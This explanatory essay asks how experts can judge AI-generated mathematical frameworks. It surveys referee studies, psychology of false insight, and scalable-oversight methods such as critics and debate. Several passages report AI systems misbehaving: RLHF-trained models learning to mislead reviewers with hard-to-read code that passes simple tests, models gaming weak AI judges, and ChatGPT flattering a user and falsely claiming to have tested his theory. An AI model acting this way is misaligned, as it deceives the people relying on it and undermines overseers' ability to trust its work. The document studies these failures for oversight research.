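- **Invented sources.** One solution quoted a theorem from a paper by Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and Guth's paper does not contain it.
- **Invented definitions.** Another solution made up a definition of a technical term and cited a paper from before anyone had defined the term for the objects in question.
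- **False statements.** Two solutions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. A third relied on inequalities between the sizes of two boxes that could not hold at every scale. Making both boxes ten times larger multiplied one side by 10,000 and the other by 100,000.
- **Missing steps.** Many solutions passed over the hardest step, sometimes by calling it standard.

The most worrying error was a small one. A solution to the problem about random processes cited a real theorem but misstated its conclusion as holding everywhere, when the theorem gives it only "almost everywhere". This is like replacing "a random number between 0 and 1 will almost certainly not be exactly ½" with "½ does not exist". The problem was hard entirely because of the exceptions. The referees caught the mistake, but the organizers note that a non-expert would have found it hard to isolate.

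Referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automatic checkers that uses the referees' reports. Its designers left out one system's solutions and kept only those on which the referees agreed, which reduced roughly 30 solutions to 16. Some of the disagreements were slight, such as whether a correct proof was flawless or needed better wording. But the referees also debated whether to reject or ask for major revisions to a solution that relied on a claim not found in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it, they had only some ideas for how to prove it.

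The referees worked under favorable conditions. They knew each problem had a short solution, and their reports compare the AI solutions with the human ones. The project treated their verdicts as correct, so it cannot show how many errors they missed. It also tested only proofs, and the organizers write that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can produce useful definitions and frameworks.

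### When referees could not finish

Even willing experts can fail to check longer proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations.

Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that, after years of work, a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that it was "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. While the review was stalled, Hales started Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof so that a computer could check it. The journal published the main paper in 2005, and Flyspeck finished in 2014.

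The conjecture was true, so the referees' confidence was well placed. They also reported accurately what they could not do. Their difficulty was the amount of checking, which a computer could take over because nobody disputed what the calculations were supposed to show.

Experts can also be right about a proof without checking it. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to look for a mistake, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one, and suggested that Fukui try writing his in Lean. When he did, he found the gap. He had shown that an expression was not the square of a polynomial, but he needed to show that its values were never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which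 is a square number.

The reviewer had made a forecast from the record of earlier attempts. Such a forecast is no more reliable than the record, which for AI systems can depend on which ones people tested and how much time they allowed. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in late April 2026, several leading models tried the ten First Proof problems with a 30-minute limit and solved none. About a month later, the four systems in the main test had up to 24 hours and solved seven between them.

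### A framework that experts could not agree on

The nearest human precedent for a machine-made framework is the work of Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University. In 2012, he posted four long papers developing his inter-universal Teichmüller theory and claimed to have used it to prove the abc conjecture. Most number theorists could not follow the papers.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Multiplying the different primes that divide a, b or c, each used once, gives a number r that is usually larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so r is 210. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where r is only 30. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > r^(1+ε).

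In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in Mochizuki's proof of Corollary 3.12 that they said no small change could repair. The corollary is an inequality that would imply the abc conjecture. Roughly, Mochizuki's theory makes several copies of the same mathematical objects, measures a quantity in each copy and compares the results. Scholze and Stix argued that nothing in the proof requires the copies to be different. Once they treated the copies as the same and kept track of how the measurements convert, the inequality became too weak to be useful. Mochizuki replied that the copies must stay distinct and that merging them removed an essential part of the theory.

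A journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. He is its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision. Publication did not persuade most mathematicians. Kirti Joshi takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). He thinks a theory of the kind Mochizuki describes exists, but that Mochizuki never defined its central structures well enough to establish that there is more than one of them.

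Hales's referees agreed on what his proof of the Kepler conjecture meant but could not finish checking it. Experts on the abc papers, by contrast, disagree about what the objects are, so more checking by the same people would not settle the dispute. Writing the argument in Lean might, because a formal proof has to specify when two objects count as equal and how to get from one to another.

Two such efforts were under way in 2026. In April, Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presented skeletal Lean code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. He treats formalization partly as a way to communicate the theory. The ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan runs a separate effort, Project LANA, which also aims to build a Lean library for the area of mathematics behind the theory. In July, Project LANA had not yet judged whether the theory proves the abc conjecture, and did not rule out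 a gap.

On December 7, Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had used Claude to prove the abc conjecture and many other famous statements in number theory. Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026) reports that he had released only the formal statements, with placeholders for the proofs. He wrote that the key was finding "the right definition". If so, experts will soon have a new concept to judge as well as a proof. A valid proof would settle the conjecture without showing whether Mochizuki's argument works.

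### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

In most sciences, an idea comes with no proof to check. Researchers have to decide whether it is promising enough to spend months on.

Chenglei Si and colleagues ran two studies of how well experts judge ideas for research on language models. In the first, from 2024, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, without knowing which were which. For the second, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

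The study measures how much experts change their minds once they can see results. Reviewers of a finished paper can judge whether the method worked and the experiments were fair, while reviewers of a proposal mostly have to guess. The study does not measure whether an idea is right or will matter in ten years, because the final scores are also expert opinions. The sample is small, all the ideas came from one field, and an idea could get a poor result because someone carried it out badly. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is a poor guide to the quality of current ones. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who had been too impressed by ideas that sounded new.

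In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey, asking scientists about questions they knew well. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 took part. For each preprint, the researchers extracted the question it addressed and had AI models propose hypotheses without seeing the scientist's own. Each scientist then rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them.

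Authors cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. Each extra point for probability was associated with an extra 0.31 points of willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated more probable and more feasible but less novel. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even when they rated them as highly as others did.

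Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey cannot show whether these ratings were accurate. Authors may have good reason to favor ideas like their own, since they know the field and chose their hypothesis with care. But they would give the same ratings if they found familiar ideas easier to believe. Either way, a machine-only concept would be at a disadvantage because it resembles nothing its reviewers have worked on.

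Si and colleagues found that experts overrated AI ideas, whereas the survey suggests that experts may resist unfamiliar ones. Both can be true, because reviewers can give an idea a high score for novelty and still not want to spend a year on it. Neither study justifies relying on a rating, high or low, instead of trying the idea.

### Conditions for reliable judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had studied expert intuition from opposing perspectives, concluded in a joint 2009 paper that it deserves trust only if the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Mathematicians often get such feedback. Someone who proposes a false lemma may see a counterexample the same afternoon. A scientist choosing between research ideas may wait years for a result, and rarely learns how the ideas nobody pursued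 would have turned out.

Judgment is also more reliable when reviewers can check the steps of an argument separately. The First Proof referees could reject a solution because of one misquoted theorem, without solving the problem themselves. Litt could judge the number theory in the unit distance disproof although he had little experience with the problem it solved. Reviewers of Mochizuki's papers can locate the disputed corollary but cannot judge it separately, because they first have to settle what the theory's objects are.

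Familiar vocabulary helps reviewers because they can compare how a term is used with what they already know. Reviewers recognized the invented definition in First Proof because they knew the correct one. They could not make that comparison for a term that a machine had introduced.

Reviewers may be able to learn a new framework's vocabulary, but they should check whether they have learned it before relying on their judgment. One test would be to give them sound arguments in the framework mixed with copies that contain a deliberate mistake, in an area where a proof assistant has already confirmed which arguments are sound. If reviewers cannot tell the two apart, their approval of the next argument is very weak evidence that it is sound.

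## Why can an error look like an insight, and when would nobody notice?

Reviewers who cannot tell a sound argument from a faulty one may still feel sure that they can. Most people know the feeling of suddenly understanding something, and psychologists have measured how reliable that feeling is.

### The feeling of insight

For short puzzles, the feeling of insight is a good guide to whether an answer is right. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) gave people four kinds of puzzle, with about 15 seconds for each puzzle. In one kind, people had to find a word that goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). Participants then reported whether their answer came suddenly or step by step. Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that 94% of the sudden answers to the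 word puzzles were right, compared with 78% of the step-by-step answers. On picture puzzles the figures were 78% and 42%.

Salvi and colleagues think this is because an insight arrives complete or not at all, whereas someone reasoning step by step can run out of time and guess. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* found a similar gap among more than 400 people. On one set of word puzzles, 63% of their sudden answers were right, compared with 38% of their other answers.

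A feeling of insight is less informative when a problem has no single right answer. In *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), 100 people solved word puzzles and thought of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. On the puzzles, the average correlation between how strong an insight felt and whether the answer was right was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the creative uses, the correlation between the strength of the insight and independent judges' scores was only 0.16. People still rated their own ideas as much more creative when the insight felt strong.

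McGuinness and colleagues also reanalyzed diaries in which 53 writers and 45 physicists had recorded their most creative ideas for two weeks. Six months later, the writers' average rating of ideas that had come with an insight had fallen from 5.07 to 4.59 out of 7, while the physicists' had risen from 3.98 to 4.45. Physicists can often test an idea against a calculation, which may explain the difference, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Deciding whether a new framework is a good way to see its subject seems more like judging a writer's idea than a physicist's.

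Researchers can also produce false insights deliberately. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, asked 150 students to memorize lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then to unscramble other words. One was "endanger", with its letters arranged to look like a scrambled "gardener". On such trials, students gave a wrong answer with a feeling of insight 37% of the time, compared with 7% to 9% for other words. They rated the strength of their false insights at 5.81 out of 10 and of their true ones at 6.12, so the strength of an insight would be little help to them in judging whether it was true.

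People can even transfer a feeling of insight to a claim that did not cause it. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people factual statements, some with a scrambled word, as in "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". Participants who unscrambled the word rated the statement as truer, even if it was false, and the effect was strongest when the solution came with an insight.

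A second study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. People rated the truth of these claims at an average of 7.21 out of 12 when they had an insight and 6.35 when they did not. A repeat with another 1,500 people found nearly the same difference. But the researchers could not control who had an insight, so some of the difference may exist because believing a claim makes an insight more likely. For example, somebody who already thinks free will is an illusion may recognise the scrambled word at once.

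In a further experiment, some participants unscrambled the word first and saw the claim ten seconds later. Their average rating was 5.98, compared with 6.94 for people who saw the unfinished claim while unscrambling the word. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the insight and the claim have to coincide. But the people who waited also hadn't seen the unfinished claim while they worked on the word, which may matter as much as the delay.

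The people in these experiments all solved small puzzles themselves, so the experiments did not measure how reliable the feeling of insight is when someone follows a machine's explanation. McGuinness and colleagues describe a theory that insights are usually right because the mind has unconsciously tested the answer against what it already knows. If so, the feeling should be least reliable for a machine-only concept, since the reviewer knows nothing to test it against.

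### When an explanation seems clear

A feeling of understanding can also build up gradually and still be wrong. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a 7-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, the participants rated their understanding lower. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiment and adds that people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, movie plots or recipes. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

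Reviewers could use the method by writing out how a framework's principles lead to one of its results before they give an opinion on the framework. This would expose gaps in their own understanding, though it might not expose a mistake in the framework.

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests why people often stop before they find such gaps. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a way to decide when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen proposes that they go by feeling, so they keep thinking while they are confused and feel free to move on once the matter seems clear. If an idea feels clear too early, they will move on before they reach its flaws.

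Nguyen then considers how somebody could fake clarity. When people come to understand something, scattered facts seem to fit together, and they can then easily sort new cases, make connections and produce explanations. Someone who designs a system of ideas without caring whether it is true can aim for exactly these experiences, much as a restaurant that ignores health can concentrate on taste. Conspiracy theories work this way, because they explain every event quickly and explain disagreement as part of the plot. The effect can also be unintentional. Nguyen thinks official scores and rankings are often misleadingly clear too, although most of their creators mean well.

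J. D. Trout, another philosopher, thinks scientists should ignore the feeling and look at whether a theory predicts well. Nguyen replies that this is fine for a scientific community that has decades, but not for a person who has to decide this week. He also points out that some subjects have no obvious test. Falling bridges expose a bad theory of bridge building, but no comparable event exposes a bad theory of morality.

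Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more experiments. Some of the evidence he cites is about ease of reading, such as the finding that people are more likely to believe a statement in a legible typeface. This does not show that experts abandon an important inquiry because it feels finished. People can also abandon an inquiry because the work is too obscure, as many of Mochizuki's readers did.

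### What selection does to the odds

Reviewers with excellent judgment can still approve mostly unsound work if sound work is rare. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 frameworks and 5% of them are sound. Reviewers pass 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones:

sound and passed: 50 × 0.9 = 45

unsound and passed: 950 × 0.1 = 95

share of passed frameworks that are sound: 45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%.

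The reviewers judged 90% of the candidates correctly, and about two-thirds of what they approved is wrong.

A second panel with the same success rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first panel's. It would leave about 40 sound frameworks and 10 unsound ones, so 81% of the survivors would be sound. But if the second panel has the same training and makes the same errors, it passes all 95 unsound frameworks again and rejects a tenth of the sound ones, and the sound share drops to 30%.

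Some errors might convince any panel. If 1% of unsound candidates are like this, a search through 100 unsound candidates has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. For 500, the chance is over 99%. A person who comes up with one or two frameworks in a lifetime is unlikely to hit on such an error by accident. But a machine can generate hundreds of candidates and put forward the one that looks most convincing, even if nobody intends to deceive.

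These percentages are invented, and a real system's candidates would resemble one another, so a search would find new kinds of error more slowly than the formula implies. The arithmetic still shows why formal proof is so valuable. Even if a proof assistant accepted one in every 10,000 invalid proofs, more than 99% of the proofs it accepted from a pool like this one would be valid.

### Training on approval

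Training language models on human approval resembles this search. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A convincing wrong answer can score as high as a correct one.

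One known result is flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval training also makes mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who could program, who had ten minutes for each program. After the training, reviewers approved more of the work, but it was hardly any more accurate. On questions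 that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers were much more likely to approve the later version:

| Task | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Reviewers tended to check a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. It learned to write programs that were hard to read but passed simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that reviewers wrote, but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the reviewer's first test. The reviewers of the trained model's programs put in no less effort, and spent slightly longer on them.

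In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this experiment. The training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and the reward model never saw the passages. When they supplied the full text and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They retested only one of the experiment's three versions, without human reviewers. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

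The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can usually earn approval by being right. They may be more relevant to unfamiliar frameworks. The reward model could reward only what sounded good because it had no passage to compare an argument with, and someone reviewing a concept that only a machine could invent may have a similar problem.

Other work also found that answers can win more approval without being more accurate. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training a model to win approval raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the study's tests, the same training made the model more likely to use empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that are true but misleading.

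If such training doubled the share of unsound frameworks that reviewers pass, from 10% to 20%, the reviewers would notice only that they were approving more. The share of approved frameworks that are sound would fall from 32% to 19%.

### False breakthroughs with chatbots

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number π. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reconstructed the episode from the full transcript. The chatbot told Brooks that his theory could break the encryption that protects banks and the internet, and said it had tested this successfully. He wrote to security experts and government agencies to warn them.

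Brooks had doubts and asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of this was real. It reassured him each time. Hardly any of the experts replied. Finally he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it said the discovery was not real.

Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, noticed that it mixed technical and informal meanings of the same words. A reader without mathematical training would find this very hard to spot, because each sentence sounds like mathematics. Tao also warned that language models often cheat when they have to write code to verify something.

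Gemini helped partly because it had not seen the conversation. When the reporters gave Gemini and Claude parts of the transcript to continue, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and found that more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with him.

The Wall Street Journal reported a similar case from the same spring. A 30-year-old man in Wisconsin asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, and it encouraged him instead. He became manic and needed hospital treatment, and his mother discovered what had happened when she read the conversation.

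We can't tell from news reports how common such cases are, and these two involved amateurs and a 2025 chatbot. But Brooks asked for confirmation, raised objections and wanted to see tests, which is much of what a careful person would do. His mistake was putting nearly all his questions to the same source, so 50 checks gave him little more evidence than one would have.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

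Experts can also miss a large error in their own subject. By 2022, professional Go players had been learning from superhuman programs for several years. One of the strongest was KataGo, which had taught itself by playing many millions of games. That year Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could use a copy of KataGo to predict its replies. Training it took at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

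Ordinary amateurs can beat the opponent, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one mistake. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent leaves a small group of its stones for KataGo to encircle, then slowly surrounds the resulting ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A decent amateur would see the danger many moves earlier.

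People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. The method also worked against other leading programs.

Nobody had noticed the flaw because such rings hardly ever appear in games between strong players, who have no reason to set them up. KataGo's record was evidence of its strength only in positions that normally arise. The researchers found the flaw by searching for ways to make KataGo lose, which professionals who wanted to learn from the program had no reason to do.

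The flaw was hard to repair even after it was known. KataGo's developers added examples of these positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried two other defenses. They trained attackers and defenders against each other for nine rounds, and they built a program with a different kind of neural network in case the usual design was the cause. They then trained new attackers against all three programs. The attackers won 91% of their games against the updated KataGo, 81% against the program trained over nine rounds, and 78% against the program with the different network. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

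Go is a favorable case for finding errors because people already understood encircled groups better than KataGo did, and the rules settle who has won. If KataGo had made the same kind of mistake about something people could not judge for themselves, the lost games would still have exposed it. In a subject without a final score, there might be nothing comparable to expose a framework's mistakes.

### Illusions of understanding in science

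The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in the journal Nature in 2024 that AI could leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: summarizing research, standing in for human participants, analyzing large data sets and reviewing papers. People easily mistake knowledge that others have for their own, and Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to do the same with a trusted AI system. They distinguish three illusions:

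- Scientists think they understand a phenomenon in depth because an AI system predicts it well.
- They think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
- They think the tools have no point of view, when in fact these reflect their training data and the people who made them.

The second illusion is the most troubling for machine-made frameworks, because a field could adopt one, get good results from it and gradually stop asking the questions it handles badly. Messeri and Crockett, who warn that science may "produce more but understand less", compare this narrowing to growing a single crop, which raises output but makes the whole harvest vulnerable to one pest.

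There is some evidence of narrowing. In a 2026 study of more than 40 million papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish much more and are cited much more, but that research that uses AI covers a range of topics about 5% smaller overall. This does not show that scientists are under an illusion, since they may know what they have left out.

One reply is that such illusions are normal in science and don't depend on AI. As early as 2009, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argued that scientists, too, probably overestimate how deeply they understand things. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) go further in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, arguing that all scientific understanding is partial.

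Isaac Newton once gave a right answer and a convincing but wrong reason for it. In the 1690s, somebody asked him which of three bets was best: at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, or at least three with 18. Newton calculated correctly that it was the first. The chance of winning is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%, compared with 62% for the second bet and 60% for the third. But he also gave an explanation in words, roughly that a player who needs two sixes may throw one and still win nothing. That reason would apply equally to dice loaded to show a six a quarter of the time, yet with those dice the second bet is better than the first, at 84% to 82%. Anyone who checked only the original bets would not have found the error.

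Shiffrin and colleagues also stress that partial understanding is useful. Airplane designers rely on equations whose consequences they cannot fully explain, and they test wings in wind tunnels before building them. Incomplete understanding is therefore not in itself a reason to reject a framework, but this way of working is sensible only when there is a way to test the results, such as a wind tunnel.

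Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, objects to the word "illusion". A scientist who treats every explanation as provisional, and keeps trying to refute it, is not deceived about how much anyone understands. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, which means publishing a prediction and the plan for testing it before seeing the data. Preregistration makes it harder to explain away a failure, so it protects well against the first illusion. It helps much less with the second, because researchers can preregister only the hypotheses they have thought of.

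### When an error stays undetected

An undetected error is a mistake that passes every check the available reviewers are able to make. It does not have to be subtle, as the Go programs showed. The following conditions help an error to survive, and the first two can each be enough on their own:

- **Failures are out of the way.** The framework gives good results wherever people normally use it, and nobody has a reason to try it elsewhere.
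- **Nothing counts as a failure.** If a definition leaves out something important, there may be no lost game or collapsed bridge to reveal it.
- **Nobody has put the idea to work.** Experts lowered their scores for AI research ideas only after other people had spent weeks carrying them out.
- **The checks share a weakness.** Reviewers with the same training, or repeated questions to one chatbot, can all miss the same thing.
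- **The search favored convincing errors.** Reviewers see only the candidates that survived, and those may have survived because people like them find them persuasive.
- **The framework feels finished.** It explains new cases so easily that further checking seems a waste of time.
- **Critics cannot get at it.** KataGo's attackers could play it as often as they liked and study its replies. Outsiders may have no such access to a framework that runs only on a company's private system, and may never see the candidates that the company discarded.

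## Can other AI systems help people check?

AI systems can search for errors faster than people can and raise objections without tiring. A person who cannot judge a whole framework might still be able to judge small disputes about it that machines have identified.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a long change to a program, and a second objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the calculation, and the second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. A person can quickly check which version the program uses without understanding the rest of it.

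This settles one objection, but the program could still have other faults that the second system isn't good enough to find.

### AI critics

The simplest method is to have a model list possible flaws and let a person decide which are real. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw such lists found about 50% more flaws in summaries than they did without help. Models also list flaws that don't exist, so people have to check each one.

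*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic is useful, using a weaker model in place of a human judge. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, lowering the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with when the solver defended its work unopposed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the solver and critic reply to each other added almost no benefit beyond the first critique.

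Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic has to be better than the judge at spotting errors to help. Researchers can measure that skill only on problems with known answers, and a critic that does well on those may do worse on a new framework.

A critique can be wrong too, so people can review critiques of critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. One AI model answered 46% correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53%, and people who critiqued the AI's critiques reached 56%. The gains are modest, and exam mathematics uses only concepts that people already teach.

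Critics can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers to mathematics problems. As with training on human approval, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted. When a critic commented on each answer first, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. With the critic, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers based the reward on the true answers.

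Kenton and colleagues also limited the critic to at most 150 words per critique. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers acknowledge that the limit can exclude explanations the judge needs. An objection to an unfamiliar framework could easily take more words than that to explain.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two systems argue in front of a human judge:

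1. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Only the winner gets a reward, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because if one were better than Bali, Alice could have won by naming it at the start.

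Using another AI system as an opponent is a promising way to check claims that a framework leaves out nothing important. No certificate can establish such a claim, but the opponent can try to name something missing. If it fails, that supports the claim only to the extent that the opponent would have noticed an important omission if there were one.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE by judging a debate between two systems that play perfectly. A judge who only checks certificates from one system is limited to NP. Interactive proofs also reach PSPACE, but in those the checker catches a lying prover by asking random questions, whereas debate relies on an opponent to expose the lie.

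For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes up to a million, when there are 78,498. She has to split her total between the numbers up to 500,000 and those above, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, one number is left, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and test that number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in general, the part of a debate a judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly fixed amount.

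The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final small question right. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where this is true.

"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the way AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, since even a novice can see who has won a game of Go. The comparison now looks less reassuring because KataGo learned the same way, and playing against its own copies never exposed its mistake about encircled groups. Two copies of a language model may also share a blind spot, in which case neither will point it out.

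### Errors that neither side can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano found this in *Debate update* when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

One of Barnes and Christiano's illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime. An honest debater can show this with a test that doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick, but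 they could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they studied.

A dishonest debater can support a wrong answer with a claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true, without finding out whether it is. After many such steps, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some honest ones are just as long and would also fail if one step were wrong.

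An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), dealt with debaters whose computing power is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that it avoids obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For the programming example, this would mean documenting every piece of the code in advance. Their own method, prover-estimator debate, avoids this:

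1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

If Bob suspects an error, he can give low probabilities without finding it. Alice cannot find the error either, so she cannot reliably show that any particular probability is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to Alice's. Three of them found and corrected an error in an earlier version of their main theorem.

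But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The method therefore works only for claims with at least one supporting argument that would survive small changes in these probabilities. Long mathematical proofs usually fail this condition, but a proof assistant can check those. The restriction matters more for arguments that need human judgment at many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reasonably suggest distrusting such an argument if one mistake would invalidate it.

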